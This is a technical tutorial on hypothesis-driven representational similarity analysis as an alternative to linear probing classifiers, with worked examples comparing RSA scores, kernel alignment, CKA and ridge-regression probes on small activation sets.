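# Hypothesis-driven representational similarity analysis as an alternative to probing classifiers

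## Layers, probes and dissimilarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying how a neural network or a brain represents a set of inputs. A researcher records the internal activity each input produces, measures the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, and compares the resulting table of distances with a second table. In hypothesis-driven RSA, the second table comes from a theory about the inputs, e.g. that sentences with similar grammar should lie close together. RSA grew out of psychology and neuroscience, and researchers now also use it on artificial networks that process language, speech or images. Researchers studying these networks more often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from the network's internal activity.

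### Activation vectors

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. Each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer, typically by taking a weighted sum and applying a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. For each input, a layer with 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 numbers, called the layer's activation vector for that input. This vector gives the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, so a set of inputs corresponds to a cloud of points.

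Some networks produce more than one activation vector per input, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them. A language model, for example, produces one for every word of a sentence. In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) averaged the word vectors from the language models BERT and ELMo to get a single vector per sentence.

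Nobody assigns roles to a network's units, so their activations come without labels. A translation network, for instance, is trained on pairs of sentences without the grammatical rules that were built into older translation systems. It may still learn to distinguish a subject from an object, but its activations don't directly show whether it has, or in which layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this opacity as a main motive for this line of research. What a layer encodes is the set of input properties that its activation vectors reflect.

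### Linear probes

Suppose the property is whether an image shows a cat or a dog. The researcher runs the network on a collection of labelled images, leaves its weights untouched, and stores the activation vector that one layer produces for each image. A linear probe then assigns a weight to every unit, adds up the weighted activations and applies a threshold. If h is the activation vector, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe answers "dog" when

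w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b > 0

and "cat" otherwise. An optimisation procedure chooses w and b to get as many labels as possible right on one part of the collection, the training set. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images. For a property with many values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe computes one weighted sum per value and picks the largest. For a continuous property it is a regression.

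A probe should be tested on held-out images because it has as many weights as the layer has units. With 1,000 units and 500 training images, some choice of weights will usually separate the images under any labelling, even a random one. The test should also use different images, not just new responses to the training images. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) make this point about brain recordings in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. A classifier trained on responses to two particular pictures will recognise new responses to those pictures even in the retina, where responses to cats and dogs in general are thoroughly entangled. Only a test on different cats and dogs can show whether the classifier distinguishes the categories. Using different images is even more important in an artificial network, because the same image ordinarily yields exactly the same activation vector each time,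 so repeating an image tests only the probe's fit to its training set.

When a linear probe does well on new inputs, the property is linearly decodable from the layer. Researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the property. Neuroscientists also call the information "explicit", meaning that a neuron further along could read it out directly. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks because a unit in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum. Belinkov notes that researchers have variously taken high accuracy as a sign of the representation's quality, its readability or the extractability of the information, often without defining these words. He also notes that they have taken low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent or present only in an unusable form. Researchers dispute how much of this a probe's accuracy can support, partly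 because the probe itself learns from the labels.

### Tables of distances

A two-class linear probe classifies inputs by their position along one direction in activation space. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a methods paper on RSA, describes this as revealing a single projection of the geometry. RSA instead starts from the distances between the inputs' activation vectors.

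A dissimilarity matrix, often called an RDM (representational dissimilarity matrix), has one row and one column for each input. The cell in row i and column j holds the distance between the activation vectors of inputs i and j. The diagonal is all zeros because each input is at distance zero from itself, and the matrix is symmetric because the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i. This leaves n(n − 1)/2 distinct distances for n inputs, or about 2.8 million for the 2,368 newspaper sentences that Abdou and colleagues used.

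"Distance" can mean several things. Three measures are common, here for two activation vectors a and b:

- The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of (aₖ − bₖ)² over all units k. It responds to every difference between the vectors, including a difference in overall size.
- The cosine distance is 1 − a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products aₖbₖ and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It compares directions and ignores lengths.
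- The correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between a and b across the units. It amounts to subtracting from each vector its own mean and then taking the cosine distance. It runs from 0 for perfectly correlated vectors through 1 for uncorrelated ones to 2 for perfect opposites.

The squared Euclidean distance between the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) is 1,134, while their cosine and correlation distances are both zero. If the second vector is (11, 12, 13), the squared Euclidean distance is 300, the cosine distance is about 0.05 and the correlation distance is again zero. Choosing a distance therefore involves an assumption about what counts as a difference. Abdou and colleagues chose the correlation distance because it removes differences in mean and variance. That is sensible if the overall level of activity is a nuisance, but a mistake if the network uses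 the level to carry information.

### Correlating two matrices

Researchers compare two dissimilarity matrices for the same inputs by listing the cells above each matrix's diagonal in the same order and correlating the two lists. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) warn against including the diagonal, whose zeros are the same in every such matrix and would inflate the agreement.

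A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Network A has a layer of two units and network B a layer of three. Both receive the words *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus*. In the same order, the activation vectors are (0, 1), (1, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 0) in A, and (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) in B. The squared Euclidean distances between the words are as follows.

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
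|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 1 |
| cat, car | 10 | 8 |
| cat, bus | 17 | 9 |
| dog, car | 5 | 9 |
| dog, bus | 10 | 8 |
| car, bus | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.79. It measures how nearly the distances in one network are a linear function of the distances in the other. When there is no reason to expect a linear relationship, researchers use a rank correlation, which measures only how well the two matrices agree on the order of the distances. Spearman's coefficient, the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is 0.74 here. Abdou and colleagues used another rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, on the advice of Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. For every pair of cells, it compares which cell is larger in each matrix. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by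 the total number of pairs. Ties add nothing to the numerator, so tau-a does not favour a matrix with many equal entries, whereas Spearman's coefficient can.

Statistical tests must account for the fact that the cells are not independent observations. A single odd sentence among 100 affects 99 of the 4,950 distances. The standard remedy is to shuffle the labels of the inputs in one matrix many times, recompute the correlation each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the original correlation.

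The example compared A and B without matching their units, and with two units against three, no one-to-one match was possible. As Kriegeskorte (2009) explains in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, the comparison works because the rows and columns of both matrices stand for the same inputs. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Any data that give distances between the inputs can be compared this way. Abdou and colleagues imagine having three kinds of data for five sentences: the hidden states of a language model, a weighted count of the words, and the time that readers' eyes rested on the text. These share no units of measurement, but each yields ten distances, so one can test whether the eye movements agree better with the network or with the word counts.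 The drawback is that RSA discards the identity of the units. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes every activation vector but not the Euclidean distances between them.

### Where the idea came from

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among mental representations match the relations among the things they represent. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. For example, the representation of a square should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, though it need not itself be square.

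Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied the idea to artificial networks. Paul Churchland had suggested that the meaning of a concept is its position in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that one could then never establish that concepts in two networks have the same meaning, since the networks' spaces have different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell answered that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances between activations do. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours, then correlated the distances between hidden-layer activations across networks. The correlation averaged 0.934 among networks with three to ten hidden units that received the same form of input. The correlation between hidden-layer distances and raw-input distances averaged only 0.232. Networks that received the colours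 in two very different codes correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. A journal article on the procedure followed in 2000.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the name and the full framework in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Neuroscientists had brain scans, single-cell recordings, behavioural data and computational models, but no way of matching the channels of one to the units of another. The paper proposed comparing dissimilarity matrices computed from each, and used them to compare a range of computational models with human brain responses to pictures of objects.

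### Comparing a network with a hypothesis

Much of the later work compares one network with another, or a network with a brain. Abdou and colleagues measured, for each sentence, how well two layers agreed on its distances to all the other sentences. The less two adjacent layers near the middle of BERT agreed, the longer readers had looked at the sentence (a correlation of −0.88 between agreement and viewing time). This correlation does not show what the layers disagree about. Even a close match between two matrices does not show which property of the inputs either of them reflects.

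Hypothesis-driven RSA replaces one of the two networks with a hypothesis matrix, whose distances the researcher computes from a theory. Kriegeskorte observes that the theory need not be a working model, provided that it predicts which inputs a representation should keep apart. In the example above, the theory might be that the layer groups animals and vehicles. The hypothesis matrix then has 0 for *cat, dog* and *car, bus* and 1 for the other four pairs. Its Pearson correlation with the distances, the RSA score, is 0.79 for network A and 0.99 for network B. Network A scores lower because its distances vary more among the pairs that the hypothesis treats as equal. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which correlation was used. Kendall's tau-a ignores this variation and gives both networks 0.53, because in both networks every mixed pair is further apart than every matched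 pair. With so many ties in the hypothesis, 0.53 is the highest value possible here.

### The untrained baseline

A probe's score also needs a baseline. Belinkov asks how to interpret a score of 87.8, and the answer depends on how well the same probe would do with less information. One simple baseline is a classifier that always gives the most frequent answer. A stricter one is the untrained baseline, which repeats the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

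A layer with random, untrained weights still generally produces different activation vectors for different sentences, so a probe can learn from them. Several studies that Belinkov reviews found that probes recover a significant amount of information from such networks. Distances between activation vectors call for the same caution, although no model is fitted to them. Sentences that share most of their words tend to produce similar vectors even in an untrained network, so any hypothesis matrix that places such sentences close together, including a grammatical one, can earn a positive RSA score before training.

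The researcher can credit training only with the difference between the two scores. If a trained network scores 0.30 and its untrained counterpart scores 0.28, the layer's distances do fit the hypothesis, but nearly all of that fit was present before training and came from the inputs and the architecture.

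## Turning a hypothesis into a matrix

In hypothesis-driven RSA, a researcher chooses a set of inputs, predicts which pairs of them a layer should place close together, and encodes this prediction as a hypothesis matrix. The researcher then computes the network's dissimilarity matrix for the same inputs and correlates it with the hypothesis matrix, with matrices for rival hypotheses, and with null matrices, which have the same form as the hypothesis matrix but contain no relevant information. None of these steps involves fitting anything to the network's activations.

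### Choosing the inputs

The inputs limit which hypotheses an analysis can distinguish. If every animal word in a list is short and every tool word is long, the matrices for animacy and word length are nearly identical, and correlations can't separate the two hypotheses. Researchers therefore vary the properties independently where possible. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, a study of human brain activity, used 256 images that varied in contrast, colour, orientation and spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is). The correlations between the hypothesis matrices for these four features were all within 0.01 of zero.

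Testing a hypothesis about sentences takes more care. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, asked whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than it reflects another nearby noun. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", and let every noun appear in either position, so in some sentences the cars were the subject and the doctors were beside them. They also made the two nouns in each sentence both singular or both plural, because otherwise the form of the verb (*is* or *are*) would have revealed which noun was the subject.

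The number of inputs also matters, because the number of pairs grows with its square. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each word before any further processing. For one hypothesis they had 21,500 usable words, and comparing every pair would have required 231 million distances. They instead sampled 3,000 words, which required about 4.5 million distances, and repeated the analysis five times to check that the result did not depend much on the sample.

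### Filling in the cells

In the simplest hypothesis matrix, two items are at distance 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't, as in the earlier example of animals and vehicles. Papadimitriou and Prince built one for parts of speech, in which *bring* and *send* are at distance 0 and *bring* and *table* are at distance 1. Many English words belong to more than one class, so they counted a word as a member of each class in which it occurred at least five times in a hand-corrected corpus. *Walk* can then be at distance 0 from both *table* and *bring*, although *table* and *bring* are at distance 1 from each other. No arrangement of points has these distances, so even an ideal layer could not match the matrix perfectly.

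A graded matrix also has values in between. Another of Papadimitriou and Prince's matrices combines parts of speech with tags from the online dictionary Wiktionary, such as *transitive* or *informal*. Two words are at distance 0 if they share both, 0.25 if they share only the part of speech, and 0.5 if they share only a tag. Papadimitriou and Prince describe the scheme as a heuristic for the intuition that sharing both matters more than sharing one. Only the order of these distances affects their results, because they used Kendall's rank correlation.

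Graded values can also come from human ratings. The SimLex-999 dataset contains similarity ratings by 500 people for 999 pairs of words. Most of the other possible pairs of these words are unrated, so the full matrix would be largely empty. Papadimitriou and Prince therefore correlated the ratings with distances between embeddings for the rated pairs only. Because the ratings measure similarity rather than distance, a researcher has to reverse them or look for a negative correlation.

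If the property is a number, the distance between two inputs is usually the difference between their values. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used contrast levels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and counted the steps between them, so 0.9 is at distance 1 from 0.7 and at distance 3 from 0.3. Orientation needed a different rule because it repeats every 180 degrees, so lines at 67.5 and 157.5 degrees are both 45 degrees away from a line at 22.5 degrees. The choice of scale is part of the hypothesis. Papadimitriou and Prince hypothesised that words with similar frequency ranks lie close together. Differences in raw frequency would instead depend almost entirely on a few very common words such as *the*.

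Other theories need a longer calculation to produce a distance, such as comparing two syntax trees, counting the edits that turn one string of phonemes into another, or measuring the distance between word vectors from a separate model.

Different hypotheses about the same inputs give different matrices. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* compared three matrices for 30 orientations that people had learned to sort into two categories. In the graded matrix, distance grows with the angle between two orientations. In the category matrix, distance depends only on whether two orientations belong to the same category. In the discrete matrix, all orientations are equally far apart. The discrete matrix makes sense for brain data, where repeated viewings of one orientation produce different responses and the diagonal can hold a measured distance.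 It doesn't work for a network that returns the same vector every time, because every off-diagonal cell would hold the same number and correlation with a constant is undefined. Including the diagonal doesn't solve this, since *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) showed in a simulation that doing so can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data sets.

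### A four-word example

Suppose a layer has two units and produces the following activation vectors:

- *cat*: (1.5, −0.5)
- *cats*: (1.5, 0.5)
- *hammer*: (−1.5, −0.5)
- *hammers*: (−1.5, 0.5)

The first unit distinguishes animals from tools, and the second distinguishes singular from plural. The hypothesis is that the layer groups words by animacy, so the hypothesis matrix has 0 for two animals or two tools and 1 for an animal and a tool.

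| Pair | Squared distance in the layer | Animacy matrix |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cats | 0² + 1² = 1 | 0 |
| hammer, hammers | 0² + 1² = 1 | 0 |
| cat, hammer | 3² + 0² = 9 | 1 |
| cats, hammers | 3² + 0² = 9 | 1 |
| cat, hammers | 3² + 1² = 10 | 1 |
| cats, hammer | 3² + 1² = 10 | 1 |

Writing d for the layer's distances, h for the hypothesis, and d̄ and h̄ for their means, the Pearson correlation is

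r = Σ(d − d̄)(h − h̄) / √( Σ(d − d̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)² )

The mean of the distances is 6.67, and the mean of the animacy column is 0.67. Subtracting these means leaves −5.67, −5.67, 2.33, 2.33, 3.33 and 3.33 for the layer, and −0.67, −0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 for the hypothesis. The products of these deviations add up to 11.33. The squared deviations add up to 97.33 for the layer and 1.33 for the hypothesis. The RSA score is therefore 11.33 / √(97.33 × 1.33) = 0.995.

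The score falls short of 1 because the mixed pairs are at two different distances, 9 and 10, while the hypothesis assigns them equal distances. The distance of 1 rather than 0 between *cat* and *cats* does not lower the score, because the Pearson correlation does not depend on the zero point or scale of either column. If all four mixed pairs were at distance 10, the score would be exactly 1.

### Reading a score

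Real layers seldom score near 0.995. Their activation vectors reflect many properties at once, whereas a hypothesis matrix represents only one and treats inputs that match on it as identical. Lepori and McCoy call such hypotheses "almost certainly wrong" and ask only which of two is closer to the truth. Papadimitriou and Prince did not expect high scores either, because a very high score for part of speech would imply that the embeddings encode little else.

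Category matrices can also be unbalanced, with far more pairs in different classes than in the same one. With 100 words in ten classes of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs (9%) share a class. The other 4,500 cells all contain a 1, so any variation among those distances counts against the hypothesis. If distances between classes are larger on average than distances within classes by one standard deviation of the distances in either group, the Pearson correlation is 0.28. With two classes of fifty, where about half the pairs share a class, the same separation gives 0.45. Kendall's tau-a is affected even more. With ten classes of ten, it cannot exceed 0.17, even if every pair within a class is closer than every pair that spans two classes.

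A clear grouping may thus produce a low score, and a fairly high score may mean little. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that correlations between dissimilarity matrices tend to be positive even for very different representations, for the same reason that untrained networks can get positive scores. Lepori and McCoy's results show how large these correlations can be. On one set of sentences, their matrix for the verb and its subject scored 0.524, while their null matrix, which combined the verb with a random noun that was not in the sentence, scored 0.440. Both matrices contained the verb itself, which probably accounts for most of both scores. The evidence about the subject is the difference of 0.084 and the lower score, 0.478, of the matrix for the other noun in the sentence.

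Researchers therefore compare scores, and the cleanest comparisons keep the inputs and the hypothesis matrix fixed and vary the network, because the lopsidedness is then the same throughout. They can compare layers or checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Papadimitriou and Prince computed scores for 153 checkpoints of Pythia, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and found that the correlations with their semantic and syntactic measures peaked about 15% of the way through training. The timing of the peak can be informative even if nobody knows how high the scores should be.

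Comparing two hypotheses on one layer is harder if their classes differ in number or size. One of Papadimitriou and Prince's matrices used the verb classes of VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the arguments they take. As a null, they filled the same number of classes, with the same sizes, with random words. This gives the score to expect from a meaningless grouping, but it does not correct for the number or size of the classes, because random classes score about zero on average whether there are two of them or a hundred. A hypothesis with a hundred classes can therefore score lower than one with two even if the layer separates its classes just as well. Lepori and McCoy's rival matrices are easier to compare because they are all half verb and half noun, and so exaggerate the role of the noun to the same degree.

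### Shuffling the labels

Because each input affects many cells, researchers test an RSA score by shuffling the labels of the inputs, as they do when comparing any two dissimilarity matrices. In the four-word example, they randomly reassign the words to the rows of the hypothesis matrix and reorder the columns to match. The shuffled matrix still describes two classes of two words, but usually with the wrong members. The scores from many shuffles form the null distribution, which shows what scores to expect if the labels were unrelated to the layer. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the original score.

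The shuffle has to move whole inputs, not single cells. Josse and Holmes (2013) make this point about a closely related test in *Tests of independence and Beyond*. Four words have 24 possible orders, whereas six cells have 720, and four in five of those 720 do not correspond to any division of the words into two pairs. Four words are also too few for a test. Eight of the 24 orders keep the animals together and reproduce the score of 0.995, so the p-value cannot fall below one third. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven inputs, and their software requires twenty.

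This test is a low bar, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out. The paper calls treating a significant score as support for one particular model the "single-model-significance fallacy". A significant score shows that the layer's distances and the hypothesis are related, but the relation may come from a third property that correlates with both.

Shuffling also cannot decide between two rival hypotheses. Nili and colleagues explain that it simulates a case where the hypothesis is unrelated to the layer, whereas comparing rivals requires testing whether both are related to it equally well. They recommend resampling the inputs with replacement and checking how much the difference between the two scores varies. Some inputs then appear more than once in a sample, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* leaves out the zero distance between an input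 and its own copy, which every hypothesis would predict correctly.

Lepori and McCoy used a simpler method. They drew 100 samples of 200 sentences, computed both scores on each sample, and tested whether one score was consistently higher. The samples came from fewer than 1,900 sentences, so the average sentence appears in about ten samples and the samples are not independent. The p-values (below 0.001) show that the ordering is stable within this collection, but they are weaker evidence that it would hold for other kinds of sentences.

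### The same calculation under other names

Several fields developed this procedure independently. The oldest version is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases. One matrix holds the distances between cases in space, and the other holds the intervals between them in time. If cases that are close in space also tend to be close in time, the two matrices correlate. Mantel's method already shuffled the labels. His statistic was the sum of the products of corresponding cells, without subtracting the means and dividing by the spread as a correlation does. The test gives the same result with either statistic, because shuffling doesn't change the mean or spread of either matrix, so both statistics rank the shuffles in the same order.

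The Mantel test became popular in ecology and genetics, where researchers also found how it fails. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. A test at the 5% level should report a relationship in 5% of such cases. With 50 sites and the smoothest variables, it did so in 25% to 40%, and with 200 sites, in up to 55%. This happens because shuffling removes the smoothness of one variable along with any link between the two. The shuffled scores therefore vary less than scores from unrelated smooth variables, so chance similarity too often looks significant.

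Label shuffling is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A list of unrelated words meets this condition, but successive video frames or sentences from the same article may not, because neighbours are likely to resemble each other in both the layer and the hypothesis matrix.

In research on emergent communication, the same calculation is called topographic similarity. Artificial agents in these experiments develop their own code to solve a task by exchanging messages, and topographic similarity measures whether similar meanings get similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), which takes the definition from Brighton and Kirby, computes it from two lists covering all pairs of objects. One contains the cosine similarity between the objects' attributes, and the other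 contains the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one message into the other. The result is the Spearman correlation of the two lists, with its sign reversed because one list measures similarity and the other distance.

van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, treat topographic similarity as another name for RSA between messages and meanings. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) keeps the two apart, on the grounds that RSA compares a meaning space with a ground truth, while topographic similarity compares an agent's own meanings with its own messages. This is a difference in what the two tables contain. The arithmetic is the same, and when the meanings are a list of attributes that the experimenter wrote down, as in the 2018 paper, their distances form a hypothesis matrix in the sense used here.

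Topographic similarity also shows that 1 can be the wrong score to compare a result with, because even a perfectly regular code can score well below it. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) sets up a game for two language models in which the objects are strings of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and the messages are strings of twelve symbols from an alphabet of two. A perfectly regular code gives each letter its own block of three symbols. If we count the letters in which two objects differ and the symbols in which their messages differ, the Pearson correlation between the two counts over all pairs of objects is only 0.65. This is because two different letters always add one to the first count, but add one, two or three to the second. In this game, a score of 0.6 would be close to that of a perfectly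 regular code.

Kernel-target alignment comes from machine learning. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs, and some classifiers, such as support vector machines, learn from the resulting table without using the inputs in any other way. Alignment measures how well the table fits a set of labels, which helps a researcher choose a kernel before training a classifier. With labels y of +1 and −1, the target table contains the products yᵢyⱼ, which are +1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two inputs of different classes. This is a category matrix expressed in similarities. For a kernel table K over n inputs, the alignment is the cosine between the two tables:

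A = Σ Kᵢⱼ yᵢ yⱼ / ( n √(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) )

In the four-word example, the dot product of two activation vectors can serve as the kernel. The row for *cat* is then 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5, and the other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. With +1 for animals and −1 for tools, the numerator is 36 and the denominator is 4 × √82, or 36.2. The alignment is 0.994, compared with an RSA score of 0.995.

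The two numbers differ slightly because alignment includes the diagonal and does not subtract the mean of the cells. Josse and Holmes discuss a statistic of the same form from the 1970s, the RV coefficient, which compares the dot products from two sets of measurements after centring each variable. They show that one can also compute it from squared Euclidean distances after centring the rows and columns of both distance matrices. The RV coefficient has the same problem with the diagonal. They describe simulations in which it ranged only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the correlation between two data sets rose gradually from zero, while a version that leaves out the diagonal covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

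## Two meanings of "encodes": prominent in the distances, or readable by a linear probe

In the four-word example, the activation vectors for *cat*, *cats*, *hammer* and *hammers* gave an RSA score of 0.995 for animacy. The same vectors also separate singular from plural, because the second unit's activation is −0.5 for both singular words and 0.5 for both plurals. A probe that ignores the first unit and classifies a word as plural whenever the second is above zero gets all four words right. Even a probe trained only on *cat* and *cats*, with its boundary midway between them, classifies *hammer* and *hammers* correctly. Yet the RSA score for number is −0.41. One researcher could conclude from the probe that the layer encodes number, and another could conclude from the RSA score that it does not. Both calculations would be correct, but the first researcher would be using "encodes" to mean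 that a linear probe can read number from the vectors, and the second to mean that number is prominent in the distances between them.

### The number score in the four-word example

The hypothesis matrix for number has 0 for two singulars or two plurals and 1 for a singular and a plural.

| Pair | Squared distance in the layer | Number matrix |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cats | 1 | 1 |
| hammer, hammers | 1 | 1 |
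| cat, hammer | 9 | 0 |
| cats, hammers | 9 | 0 |
| cat, hammers | 10 | 1 |
| cats, hammer | 10 | 1 |

The hypothesis predicts large distances for the two pairs that are closest in the layer. The products of the deviations now add up to −4.67, and the score is −4.67 / √(97.33 × 1.33) = −0.41.

The number score is negative because there are so few words. With one word of each kind, two words that share their number always differ in animacy. The number matrix and the animacy matrix therefore correlate at −0.5, and the large distances between animals and tools pull the number score below zero. With 25 words at each of the same four points, the correlation between the matrices would shrink to −0.01 and the number score would rise to 0.10, while the animacy score would still be 0.99. The gap between the scores remains because animals and tools are three units apart along the first axis and singulars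 and plurals are one unit apart along the second, which makes the ratio of squared distances nine to one.

### Two definitions

A property is prominent in a layer if it accounts for a large share of the variance of the activation vectors. To measure this share, a researcher predicts each unit's activation from the property by linear regression, sums the variance of the predictions over all units, and divides by the total variance of the activations. This is the reverse of a probe, which predicts the property from the activations. In the example, the squared activations add up to 10, of which the first unit contributes 9 and the second 1, so animacy accounts for 90% of the variance and number for 10%. The squared distances divide in the same proportion, with the first unit contributing 36 of the total of 40 over the six pairs.

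Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) derive an upper limit on this share in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A property with one number per input can account for at most the variance along the direction in which the activation vectors vary most. In a layer whose variance is spread over hundreds of directions, that limit may be only 5%.

Claims of linear decodability usually need to be more specific. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing the model, the layer, the property, the distribution of inputs and a tolerated error. The layer represents the property linearly if some weighted sum of its activations, plus a constant, predicts the property with an average error within the tolerance. Whether the network uses the property is a separate part of the definition. Whether a probe succeeds can depend on the choice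 of property. The survey cites a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% in one of the middle layers.

This definition contains no variance term, and the weights can be as large as necessary, so the difference between singular and plural can be tiny as long as it is consistent. The definition also requires only that suitable weights exist, whereas a real probe has to find them from a limited number of labelled inputs.

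### Why variance counts for one and not the other

The difference follows from a short derivation. Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of these centred activation vectors. Its orthonormal eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are patterns across the inputs, with one number per input, and the eigenvalue lᵢ is the amount of variation in the layer that follows pattern uᵢ. Let y be the vector of labels, such as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, centred and scaled to length one. Then (uᵢ·y)² is the fraction of the labels' variation that follows pattern uᵢ, and these fractions sum to one.

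Kernel alignment, from the previous section, compares XXᵀ with the table of products yᵢyⱼ. Its numerator is yᵀXXᵀy, and writing XXᵀ as the sum of lᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ gives

A = Σ lᵢ (uᵢ·y)² / √(Σ lᵢ²)

A least-squares probe chooses weights w that bring Xw as close as possible to y. By varying w it can produce any combination of the patterns with an eigenvalue above zero, and nothing else. The best it can do is reproduce the parts of y that follow those patterns and lose the rest. The share of the labels' variance that it reproduces is therefore

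R² = Σ (uᵢ·y)², over the patterns with lᵢ > 0

Alignment weights each part of the labels by the variance of its pattern, while the probe's fit includes each part in full as long as its pattern has any variance.

In the four-word example, the eigenvalues are 9, 1, 0 and 0. The first two patterns exactly match the animacy labels and the number labels, respectively. Alignment is 9/√82 = 0.994 for animacy and 1/√82 = 0.110 for number, while R² is 1 for both. Dividing the second unit's activations by 1,000 would reduce the alignment for number to about 10⁻⁷ but leave R² at 1.

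The two formulas also imply that A can never exceed R², because l₁, the largest eigenvalue, is never greater than √(Σ lᵢ²). High alignment with a set of labels therefore guarantees that a linear function of the activations fits those labels with an R² at least as high as A, but the linear fit may be good or poor when alignment is low.

Dividing the numerator of A by the sum of the eigenvalues, instead of by the root of the sum of their squares, gives the share of variance defined above. Within one layer, alignment therefore ranks properties by prominence. Comparisons between layers are less reliable. In the example, number has 10% of the variance and an alignment of 0.110. In a layer with ten equally strong patterns, one of them number, number would still have 10% of the variance, but its alignment would be 0.316.

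*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that centring turns an RSA score into an alignment. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) extends kernel alignment to two sets of activations and centres both tables first. The cosine between two matrices of squared Euclidean distances is exactly linear CKA if both matrices are first centred so that every row and column sums to zero, and the diagonal is included. For a single list of labels, this is the alignment A, which is 0.110 for number. The ordinary Pearson score for number is −0.41, and the cosine without centring is 0.58. Williams leaves open whether researchers should centre their matrices as a rule. The scores differ enough that researchers have good reason to report which version they used, although all three put number well below animacy.

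A probe is also better at picking out weak signals because it can subtract one unit's activity from another's. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a brain recording with two channels, where one carries a signal plus noise and the other carries only noise that correlates with the noise in the first. A linear decoder gives the second channel a negative weight, which cancels much of the noise in the first. In a network, the "noise" may be another property. If one unit mixes animacy and number and a second carries only animacy, a probe can isolate number by subtracting a suitable multiple of the second unit from the first. A Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences in each unit, so the second unit can't cancel the animacy in the first.

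This freedom is also why probes need held-out inputs. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, nearly every pattern has some variance, and R² is 1 for any labels. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this for comparisons between networks. Any measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation of the activations gives the same result for all such layers, provided that their activation vectors are linearly independent. Alignment avoids this problem because it keeps the eigenvalues.

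### Ridge regression lies between them

Most probes don't have complete freedom, because their training penalises large weights. The standard form is ridge regression, which minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probe that has to turn activations of ±0.5 into labels of ±1 needs a weight of 2. For activations of ±1.5 a weight of 0.67 is enough, and the penalty on its square is nine times smaller. Number is therefore more expensive to read than animacy.

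In the solution, the penalty multiplies the part of the labels along pattern uᵢ by lᵢ/(lᵢ + λ). This leaves that part almost unchanged if the pattern's variance is much larger than λ, and shrinks it close to zero if the variance is much smaller. The table shows the fraction of each label that the probe recovers in the four-word example.

| λ | Animacy | Number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
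| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.0099 | 8.3 |

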